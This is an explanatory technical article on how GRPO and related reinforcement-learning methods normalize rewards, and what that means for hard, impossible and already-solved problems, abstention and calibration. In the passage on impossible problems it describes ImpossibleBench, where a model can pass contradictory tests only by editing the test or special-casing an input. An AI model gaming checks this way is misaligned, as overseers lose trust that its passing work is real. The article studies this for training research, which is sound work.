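# What group-relative reward normalization teaches models about hard, impossible and already-solved problems

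## How group-relative reward normalization works

Group-relative reward normalization is a step in training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The model answers the same problem several times, a program scores each answer, and the training algorithm rates each answer by comparing its score with the others' scores. The best-known algorithm that does this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Developers use it mainly for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before giving a final answer, and mainly in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Training on answers that an automatic checker marks right or wrong is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

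### The training loop

At the start of a training step, the current model writes a group of G answers to a problem from a dataset. The group size G is often 8 or 16. The answers differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. A verifier then checks each answer, by comparing the final result with an answer key for a mathematics problem or by running tests for a programming task. The simplest reward, called correctness-only, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

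The algorithm next turns the G rewards into G advantages. The optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. The loop starts again with new problems and answers from the updated model. The model never receives a worked solution, so all of its learning comes from contrasts among its own attempts.

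The adjustment follows a rule known as the policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for the model seen as a way of choosing what to write next. For a problem x and sampled answers y₁ to y_G, the parameters move in the direction

g = (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer yᵢ, ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) gives the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest, and Aᵢ is the advantage. Each answer moves the parameters in that direction if its advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the size of the advantage. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes the effect as making actions with above-average expected reward more probable and those with below-average expected reward less probable.

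Using the raw reward as the advantage gives a noisy gradient estimate. Suppose a verifier gave 11 points for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one. Every sampled answer would receive a strong upward push, and the one-point difference between correct and wrong answers would become clear only after averaging over many samples. Subtracting a baseline, a typical reward for that problem, removes the common part. The subtraction does not change the gradient on average. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so an equal push on every answer, weighted by how often the model writes it, cancels out. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the baseline as a way to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate while keeping it unbiased. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer being judged.

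### The GRPO advantage

GRPO takes its baseline from the group and then rescales the result by the group's spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Take eight answers, four of them correct. The mean reward is 0.5, so the centred rewards are +0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Every squared deviation is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of their average, 0.5. Dividing by it gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G would arrive at about +0.94 and −0.94.)

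With a single reward at the end, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a clumsy detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step. When all the rewards in a group are equal, subtracting their mean leaves zero for every answer, and the problem contributes no signal. When the rewards differ, dividing by their standard deviation also changes how much the problem counts relative to other problems.

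### Where GRPO came from, and its relatives

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less memory and computation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced PPO for tasks such as simulated robot locomotion and Atari games. PPO's baseline normally comes from a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to be expected from a given point. In language-model training, the value function is typically another network about as large as the model itself. It is also hard to train, because its estimate has to be accurate at every token, while usually only the end of an answer receives a score. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network.

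GRPO kept PPO's clipping. Several updates on one batch of answers can change a model too much, so the clipped objective removes the incentive to move a probability more than a set proportion, such as 20 percent, from its value before the updates. GRPO also added a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many reasoning projects have since switched that penalty off.

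The first GRPO run scored answers with a learned reward model, a neural network that rates answers, rather than the fixed rules later projects used, so it was not RLVR in the present sense. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers to each question, drawing from a pool of about 144,000 questions, and accuracy on the competition-level MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied GRPO with rule-based rewards to a much larger model, using 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. During training of the R1-Zero variant, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, so it did not depend on correctness alone, and a wrong answer in the required format could outscore one that ignored the format.

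GRPO is still in use. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) used it to train a nine-billion-parameter coding model on 16 tasks per step, with eight attempts per task.

Two other methods subtract a group average without the division. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, compares each answer with the mean reward of the other answers in its group, so the baseline doesn't depend on the answer being scored. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that subtracting the full group mean instead gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, a constant that the learning rate can absorb.

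*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other mean-only method, Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It uses the full group mean and also drops the original GRPO objective's division by the length of each answer. Swapping GRPO for Dr. GRPO therefore removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by length, so a difference in behaviour between the two is not by itself evidence about the standard deviation.

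| Method | Subtracted from the reward | Division by the group's standard deviation | Advantages with four of eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A learned estimate of expected reward | No | +0.5 and −0.5 if the estimate is 0.5 |
| RLOO | Mean reward of the other answers | No | +0.57 and −0.57 |
| Dr. GRPO | Mean reward of the whole group | No | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| GRPO | Mean reward of the whole group | Yes | +1 and −1 |

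Trainers can use these differences to find the cause of a habit that a model picks up in training. The habit may come from a reward that counts only correctness, from the comparison with the group mean, or from the division by the standard deviation. If it appears under RLOO as well as GRPO, the division is not necessary for it. If it also appears under PPO, the group comparison is not necessary either. If it disappears when trainers change the reward but keep the algorithm, the reward is the most likely cause.

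### Hard, impossible and already-solved problems

A problem's pass rate p is the probability that the verifier accepts the current model's answer. A hard problem has a low but nonzero pass rate, and an already-solved problem has a pass rate at or near 1. A problem is impossible for a given model and verifier if the model cannot produce a sound answer that the verifier would accept.

All three labels can change while the underlying problem stays the same. Training raises pass rates, so hard problems become solved ones. The wording of the task and the strictness of the checker also matter. In one software task that Zhang and colleagues examined, the tests enforced a requirement that the task description didn't state. Adding one sentence that stated it raised their untrained model's passes from zero to seven in eight attempts. They sort tasks by the number of passes in eight attempts into never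 solved (zero), sometimes solved (one to seven) and always solved (eight). Eight attempts are a small sample, so a model will fail all eight about two times in three on a problem with a true pass rate of 5%, and the "never solved" group therefore contains hard problems as well as impossible ones.

Impossible problems come in four kinds. Some are beyond the current model, which never writes a correct answer even though one exists and the verifier would accept it. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer, because there is no reward to learn from. Practice on other problems may later enable the model to solve these.

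Other problems have no answer as they stand, because information is missing or contradictory. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gives two examples of missing information. "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute" has a premise but no question, and "A bicycle is traveling" lacks the speed as well. When premises are missing, the unknown quantity may have no valid value or several. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, created contradictory problems. They blocked a maze at a junction that every valid path shares, then confirmed by exhaustive search that no route was left. For competition mathematics, they had a language model insert a contradiction into a solvable problem and rewrite the statement around it. Whether such a problem is impossible in training depends on the verifier. No answer to the blocked maze could pass a verifier that required a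 path, but theirs accepted "there is none" as correct.

A third possibility is that the problem is sound but the answer key is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates errors in the recorded answer from errors in the program that checks answers against it. Either can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong key inactive if the model never produces the wrong answer it contains. Every attempt then receives the same failing reward, and the computation is wasted. They call the key active if the model sometimes produces that answer, because training then rewards the error. A problem with an active wrong key has a pass rate above zero, so it looks like a problem that is merely hard.

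Zhang and colleagues found many faulty answer keys in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks taken from GitHub, where hidden tests act as the answer key. In their sample of original tasks, 74% of those that the untrained model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, against 20% of those it sometimes solved. One test, for example, depended on a private function that the task description never mentioned. To count as faulty, a test had to reject an alternative fix when actually run, and language models judged whether that fix was a reasonable reading of the task. Human annotators' labels for the same pool showed a similar gap, 61% against 21%. In this collection, then, a task the model never solved was more likely to have a faulty test than to be merely difficult.

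Finally, a model can pass some problems only by cheating the checker. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such problems by altering the tests of existing programming tasks until they contradicted the written specification. In one, the specification implies that a function should return 2, but the altered test requires 3. Code that follows the specification fails, so any pass must come from a shortcut, such as editing the test or writing a special case for that one input. These contradictory tests are also wrong answer keys, but they reward only work that departs from the specification, whereas an active wrong key can reward an honest mistake.

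On a first attempt, all four kinds of problem can produce eight zeros, and the advantage formula treats them identically. But a person would want the model to practise more on the problem that is out of reach, say that the underspecified one has no answer, give the correct solution despite a faulty answer key, and report the conflict between specification and test.

### Abstention and calibration

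Abstention means either declining to answer, which is a claim about the model, or saying that the problem cannot be solved as stated, which is a claim about the problem. Peng and colleagues train for both, with one marker for a contradictory problem and another for a problem beyond the model's capacity. *Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level mathematics questions, tests for the claim about the problem under the name "diagnostic refusal". Its graders look for a statement that the question has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with the reason. They mark as wrong both confident numerical answers and refusals that do not engage with the mathematics. A correctness-only reward gives every abstention zero, so it does not distinguish between these kinds of response. A three-way reward scores correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers differently, for example +1, 0 and a penalty.

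A model can also answer and attach a degree of confidence. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should turn out correct. The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

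ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

- On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and 45 answers are right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15.
- On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and 26 answers are right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.05.

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, where the best possible score is zero. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, and this model is overconfident on the 60 questions and slightly underconfident on the 40. A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model's confidence is informative. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

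Researchers also apply the measure to forecasts of outside events. Bereket and Leskovec had a model state the probability, from 1 to 99 percent, that disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a cell, and compared those probabilities with how often the effect occurred. Good calibration in this task concerns the uncertainty of an experiment, which differs from a model's uncertainty about its own mathematics.

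## Why problems that are always failed or always solved give no signal

### Equal rewards give zero advantages

If all eight answers in a group get the same reward, the mean equals that reward, so each centred reward is 0. This happens when all eight are wrong and score 0, and when all eight are right and score 1. *DAPO* (2025), a ByteDance recipe for training reasoning models, scores a wrong answer −1, but eight wrong answers then have a mean of −1, so their centred rewards are still 0.

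GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. For equal rewards this is also 0, and 0/0 is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows common practice and sets the advantage to 0 in this case. Other implementations add a small constant δ to the denominator, such as the 0.0001 in *ThinkPrior* (2026). If every answer earns the same reward c, each advantage is then, as *BV-Blend* (2026) proves,

A = (c − c) / (0 + δ) = 0

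The constant prevents division by zero but doesn't create a signal. It also hardly affects mixed groups. With one correct answer in eight, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so adding 0.0001 shrinks the advantages by about 0.03%.

RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which only subtract a mean, also give zero. Subtraction is enough to remove the signal because the mean of the other seven rewards and the mean of all eight are both c.

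### The probability of a unanimous group

The model samples its G answers independently. With a pass rate of p, all of them are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the probabilities add:

P(unanimous) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.5 and we sample G = 8 answers, the chance that all eight are correct is 1/256, and the chance that all eight are wrong is the same. The group therefore gives no signal about 0.8% of the time. At p = 0.05, the chance that all eight are correct is negligible, but the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.95⁸, or 66.3%.

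| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula is symmetric, so pass rates of 0.95 and 0.99 give the same figures as 0.05 and 0.01. In groups of eight, a problem with a 1% pass rate produces a mixed group about once in 13 tries. At p = 0 the all-fail term is 1 for any G, so a larger group only adds computation. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a pass rate of exactly zero is rare when an acceptable answer exists. But a pass rate of one in a million is effectively zero, since even a group of 64 would contain no correct answers 99.99% of the time.

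A model's average accuracy on a dataset doesn't determine how many groups will be unanimous. A model that averages 50% on 1,000 problems might have a pass rate of 0.5 on every problem, in which case about eight of them would produce unanimous groups at G = 8. It might instead have a pass rate of 0 on half the problems and 1 on the other half, in which case all 1,000 would.

### How common unanimous groups are

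Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. The dataset records how often Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. They calculated that 59% of groups would be unanimous at G = 4, 44% at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. When they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were unanimous.

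By their account, the 11.2% of problems at the two extremes give no signal at any group size. This assumes that a problem with no successes in 64 attempts has a pass rate of exactly zero, and that one with 64 successes has a pass rate of exactly one. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row slightly more often than not, so some of these problems would probably produce a mixed group if the group were large enough. The calculation also uses one fixed model, but pass rates change during training.

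Measurements from actual training runs are of a similar size:

- Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH and Numina 1.5 problem sets with G = 16. Nearly 45% of groups were all-fail early in training and about 35% at the end. All-correct groups would add to these figures.
- Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged a standard GRPO run on MATH with G = 8. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced groups with no spread in their rewards, and these groups contained more than 46 million tokens. This figure combines all-fail and all-correct groups.
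- Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found that more than 35% of problems were all-fail in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At 35%, a trainer has to sample about 1.5 times as many problems to get the same number that are not all-fail.
- Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained small models to call external software. Only about 20% of problems produced differing rewards, even though the researchers had filtered their datasets before training.

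Larger groups are less often unanimous, as the formula predicts. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports this effect in training models with hundreds of billions of parameters. About 5% of groups remained unanimous even after several countermeasures.

### Why the all-correct share grows

Successful training moves problems out of the range where they give a signal. As a problem's pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the chance that all attempts in a group of G = 8 get the same reward rises from 0.8% to 43% to 92%. A hard problem that the model gradually masters therefore starts with mostly all-fail groups, then produces mixed groups, and ends with mostly all-correct ones.

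In the training run that *DAPO* describes, the number of problems with perfect accuracy kept rising, which left fewer useful problems in each batch and made the gradient noisier. Yu and colleagues reported that the share of groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Solved problems also tended to stay solved in Liu, Qian and colleagues' runs. When every answer to a problem was correct in one pass through the data, the probability that every answer would be correct in the next pass was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for multi-turn ones.

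Bay and Yearick reproduced the growth in a simulation of 6,000 problems with starting pass rates taken from Big-Math. The unanimous share rose towards one as the simulated learner mastered the problems, and the formula predicted it almost perfectly at each step. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so practice on one could not help or harm performance on another, whereas in a language model it can.

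Unanimous groups, in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, explain only part of why some problems are slow to learn. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often each problem produced a mixed group, with both failures and successes, at G = 8. Hard-to-learn problems did so in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable problems and 5.26 for easy ones. But each of the 156 hard-to-learn problems produced a mixed group in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly.

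### What still moves the model on these problems

A zero advantage removes the reward signal for one problem at one step, but the model's behaviour on that problem can still change in other ways.

GRPO's original penalty for drifting from the reference copy applies to unanimous groups too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated its effect by running GRPO only on 190 MATH problems that a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had either always or never solved in 512 attempts each. The advantages vanished, and the drift penalty dominated the update. In ordinary training, other problems move the model away from the reference copy, and the penalty pulls its answers on unanimous problems back towards what the original model would have written. If the original model often wrote that it couldn't solve a problem, the penalty would help preserve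 that behavior.

Some trainers also add an entropy term, which encourages varied output. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that unanimous groups increase the relative weight of the drift penalty and entropy term, because these groups contribute to both but not to the reward term. This could make training less stable, so the report excludes unanimous groups from its training batches. *DAPO*, which has no drift penalty, also discards them.

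Updates from other problems also affect how the model responds to problems that give no signal, because the model uses the same parameters for all problems. Practice on solvable algebra can help the model solve harder problems, and it can also change how the model responds to a problem with no answer, even though that problem never contributes a reward signal.

A secondary reward can also break the tie. If all eight answers are wrong but six earn a small bonus for following a required format, the rewards are no longer equal, and training favours the formatted answers.

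### Wrong answers and "I don't know" in an all-fail group

When a model cannot answer a question, a group of eight responses might contain seven wrong numbers stated with full confidence and one "I don't know". A correctness-only reward gives all eight a score of 0, so all eight advantages are 0, and training neither discourages the confident errors nor encourages the admission. Feng and colleagues point out that this reward treats wrong answers the same whether the model's confidence in them is high or low.

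This equal treatment comes from the reward. If the trainer keeps the group comparison but scores a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention has a mean of −0.875. Before any division by the standard deviation, the abstention then has an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer −0.125, where previously both had zero. At least one answer in the group must abstain for this to work, because eight confident errors would all score −1 and again give no signal.

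Because every answer in an all-fail group gets zero advantage, the group does not itself teach the model to bluff. If a model trained only on correctness stops saying "I don't know" on impossible problems, the reward signal behind that change must come from other problems or from groups in which some answers succeeded.

### PPO on the same problems

PPO uses no group average, so it offers a way to check whether the missing signal is peculiar to group comparison. What follows is a derivation from PPO's formulas, not an experimental result. PPO builds its advantages from prediction errors at each token t:

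δₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the estimated reward still to come, given the text so far, and Rₜ is the reward at token t. γ discounts later rewards and is 1 here. A token's advantage is a weighted sum of the errors from that token onwards.

PPO with an accurate value estimate also gives no signal on these problems. If the model always fails, the estimate is 0 at every token and every reward is 0, so every error and every advantage is 0. If the model always succeeds, the estimate is 1 until the answer ends. Each error is the reward plus the next estimate minus the current one. That is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 before the last token and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the last token, where the reward arrives and nothing follows, so every advantage is again 0.

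An inaccurate value estimate V produces nonzero advantages. If V is 0.2 throughout an always-failed problem and PPO sums the prediction errors without down-weighting later ones, every token receives an advantage of −0.2, whether it belongs to a confident wrong answer or an "I don't know". The effects of these equal advantages cancel out on average, so they add noise without favouring any answer. If PPO down-weights later prediction errors, errors in V that vary from token to token can favour some answers over others, but that preference comes from the faulty estimate, not the verifier.

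More generally, the expected reward on a problem is its pass rate, which cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. The gradient is zero at both limits because one is a minimum and the other a maximum, so it gives no direction for improvement. Before GRPO existed, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a broader result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*: the expected gradient for an individual problem shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of its reward does, even when the average reward is poor. Their proof covers both the plain policy gradient and PPO. Adam, the usual optimizer, does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which such problems still contribute very little.

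*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) replaces the group with a running estimate of each problem's expected reward, then normalizes advantages across the batch, and describes the result as a "learning signal for every sample". But when a problem is always failed and its estimate is accurate, the reward minus the estimate is 0. Subtracting the batch mean can make this value nonzero, but it is still the same for every answer the model might have given. *COPO* (2025) uses a baseline shared across problems, which gives nonzero advantages to groups whose answers all receive the same reward. It notes that a constant baseline leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged.

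Group comparison does differ from PPO when all the answers in a group happen to get the same reward. At a pass rate of 0.05, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and GRPO gives every answer in them an advantage of 0. PPO with an accurate value estimate would give each wrong answer about −0.05. Mean-only methods still lose very little on average. RLOO's average update is the exact gradient, and subtracting the full group mean keeps seven eighths of it at G = 8. With the full group mean, the only correct answer in a group gets an advantage of +0.875, and these larger but less frequent updates from mixed groups make up for the groups that give none.

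## What dividing by the standard deviation changes

### Advantages by number of correct answers

With a right-or-wrong reward, the advantages in a mixed group depend only on the group size G and the number of correct answers k. The mean reward is k/G, so subtracting it leaves (G − k)/G for each correct answer and −k/G for each wrong one. Averaging the squares of these values gives the square of the standard deviation σ:

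σ² = [k · ((G − k)/G)² + (G − k) · (k/G)²] / G = k(G − k)/G²

The standard deviation is therefore σ = √(k(G − k))/G, and dividing the centred rewards by it gives

A(correct) = +√((G − k)/k)

A(wrong) = −√(k/(G − k))

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) start from the same formulas in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* and credit them to a 2025 analysis by Youssef Mroueh. They use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same because doubling the gap between the rewards also doubles σ. In a mean-only method, the same change would double every advantage.

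For groups of eight, the formulas give these values:

| Correct answers | σ | Mean-only, correct | Mean-only, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Both methods give the largest advantage, in absolute value, to a lone success or a lone failure. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this effect stronger. With G = 8, a mean-only method gives a lone success 1.75 times the advantage of a correct answer in an evenly split group, and GRPO gives it 2.65 times. The gap between the methods grows with group size. At G = 16, a lone success gets +3.87 under GRPO, while a mean-only advantage can never exceed 1. This large advantage worries Wang and colleagues because a lone success may be a lucky guess.

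### The update from a whole group

A large advantage for one answer doesn't imply a large update from the group. When one answer in eight is correct, the other seven have advantages of only −0.38, and the eight advantages average 0.66 in size. In an evenly split group, every advantage has size 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes GRPO as putting the most emphasis on problems where nearly all the answers agree and very little on evenly split ones. This is true of the rare answer's advantage, but not of the average across the group.

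Bay and Yearick prove an exact version of this point. Recall that ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of parameter change that makes answer yᵢ more likely. Let d₊ be the average of these directions over the correct answers in the group, and d₋ the average over the wrong ones. Putting GRPO's advantages into the policy gradient gives

g = (1/G) · [k · √((G − k)/k) · d₊ − (G − k) · √(k/(G − k)) · d₋] = σ · (d₊ − d₋)

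The contrast d₊ − d₋ sets the direction of the update, towards the correct answers and away from the wrong ones, and σ sets its strength. Without dividing by σ, the update is σ² · (d₊ − d₋), which has the same direction but a different strength.

When one answer in eight is correct, the multiplier is 0.33 under GRPO and 0.11 under a mean-only method. For an even split, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.25. The one-in-eight group therefore counts 66% as much as an even one with the division and 44% as much without it. The division narrows the gap, but the even split still has the largest multiplier.

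These comparisons hold the contrast fixed. For a given problem and model, the average contrast is the same for every k, so the average update is largest at an even split. In a single group, however, the contrast varies. When d₊ is based on only one correct answer, it includes accidental features of that answer's wording, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies them along with the useful part. A single update from a lopsided group can therefore be as large as one from an even split, but noisier.

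### A different objective

The division also changes what training maximizes. With a mean-only method, the average update on a problem points along the gradient of its pass rate p, so training raises the average pass rate over all problems. Raising the pass rate from 0.05 to 0.10 on one problem counts as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 on another.

Under GRPO, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)) as the group grows, and the average update approaches ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of another function of the pass rate, because

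d/dp [2 arcsin(√p)] = 1/√(p(1 − p))

With very large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p), a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Statisticians have long applied this function to observed proportions because it makes the sampling noise roughly equal at every value of p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several training methods, including GRPO, amount to maximizing the average of some increasing function of the pass rate, and that the choice of advantage determines the function. Using the raw reward as the advantage gives p, and GRPO's advantage gives a function close to arcsin(√p).

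On the arcsine scale, improvements from 0.05 to 0.10 and from 0.90 to 0.95 each count as 0.19, while an improvement from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as 0.10. The division therefore favours nearly solved problems as much as hard ones. Both objectives are highest when the model solves everything. They differ in which problems get more of the training along the way, and in which problems the model ends up doing worse on when improving at one harms another.

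The extra weight can look bigger than it is. Per unit of improvement in pass rate, GRPO's weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. But the pass rate also becomes harder to move there. Take a toy problem with a single parameter, the log-odds of answering correctly. Its pass rate changes with the parameter at the rate p(1 − p), so the average update is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and, in large groups, to √(p(1 − p)) with it. The table compares the average update on a toy problem with a 5% pass rate to the update on one with a 50% pass rate:

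| Method | Update at p = 0.05, relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Mean-only, any group size | 19% |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 25% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 44% |

At G = 8 most of the boost disappears, because about two thirds of the groups at p = 0.05 are unanimous and contribute nothing. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO delivers only 54% of the update it would with very large groups. Reaching 95% takes 69 answers per problem at this pass rate, compared with 11 at a pass rate of 0.5.

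### The effect on a real set of problems

Bay and Yearick applied the same formulas to Big-Math, using Llama-3.1-8B's recorded pass rates. They call a problem extreme if its pass rate is below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises the extreme problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share from problems with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. In their simulated training run with groups of eight, the extreme problems' share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%. All these figures assume that the contrast between right and wrong answers is equally strong on every problem, which may not hold for a language model.

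This shift was modest, but after 150 steps of the simulation, the quarter of problems that started out hardest had an average pass rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it.

The simulation used independent one-parameter problems, not a language model, and sampled a new group for every problem at every step. Dividing by σ, which is never above 0.5, at least doubles every update, so if both methods used the same learning rate, some of the gap would come from larger updates rather than from the shift towards hard problems. Bay and Yearick say the natural next test is a full language-model run.

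### A separate bias in the group mean

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that group comparison gives correct answers to hard problems too little weight. They analyze the subtraction of the mean. Ideally, a trainer would subtract the true pass rate p from each reward. The group mean only estimates p, and in mixed groups it errs in a predictable direction.

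Suppose the true pass rate is 0.05 and each group has G = 8 answers. A mixed group has at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.125, and on average it is 0.149. A correct answer should get an advantage of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, but it gets at most 0.875. On an easy problem, the advantage is too high instead of too low. At a pass rate of 0.95, a wrong answer should get −0.95 but gets no lower than −0.875, so the penalty is too small. Yang and colleagues prove that these errors are certain whenever the pass rate is below 1/G or above (G − 1)/G.

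The bias appears only in mixed groups taken alone, because the mean is an unbiased estimate of p across all groups. In the example, all-fail groups occur 66.3% of the time and give wrong answers an advantage of 0 where the ideal is −0.05, an error of +0.05. Mixed groups occur 33.7% of the time and have an average error of −0.099, so the two errors cancel exactly when weighted by frequency.

Dividing by σ doesn't remove the skew. If the mean and standard deviation were both calculated from the true pass rate of 0.05, a correct answer would have an advantage of √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36. With a group of eight, GRPO can give it at most 2.65. A lone success therefore gets less relative weight than it would if the trainer knew the true pass rate, though still more than under Dr. GRPO. The two results are compatible because Bay and Yearick compare two objectives, while Yang and colleagues compare a small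 sample with the true value.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the model's accuracy across batches and gives hard problems more weight. Adding it to GRPO and related methods improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The gain is consistent with their diagnosis, but extra weight on hard problems might also help for other reasons.

### The case against the division

Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, argue that deriving the gradient of expected reward justifies subtracting a baseline but not dividing by σ. Dividing by σ gives each question its own weight, an effect they call a "question-level difficulty bias". They note that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually over a whole batch, which keeps the questions' relative weights unchanged.

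Their experiments don't test this argument on its own, because they removed the division by length at the same time. The main difference they report is in the length of wrong answers. Calling the effect a "bias" also assumes that the average pass rate is the right target. A developer who cares more about progress on very hard problems might prefer the arcsine objective, so Bay and Yearick treat the division as a modelling choice.

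Another objection is that dividing by a small σ can produce unstable gradients, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns. The risk is limited for right-or-wrong rewards, because σ is never below 0.33 in a mixed group of eight. With graded rewards, σ can be arbitrarily small. If seven answers earn 0.50 and the eighth earns 0.51, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, as much as a lone correct answer among seven failures. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence and scores them on a continuous scale, leaves out the division for this reason.

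### The case for the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of choosing the step size for each problem. Gradient methods move the parameters along the current slope, and a long step overshoots where the curvature is high, meaning that the slope changes quickly. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the curvature of a problem's pass rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). Problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves therefore have low curvature and tolerate longer steps. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)) lengthens the steps for these problems.

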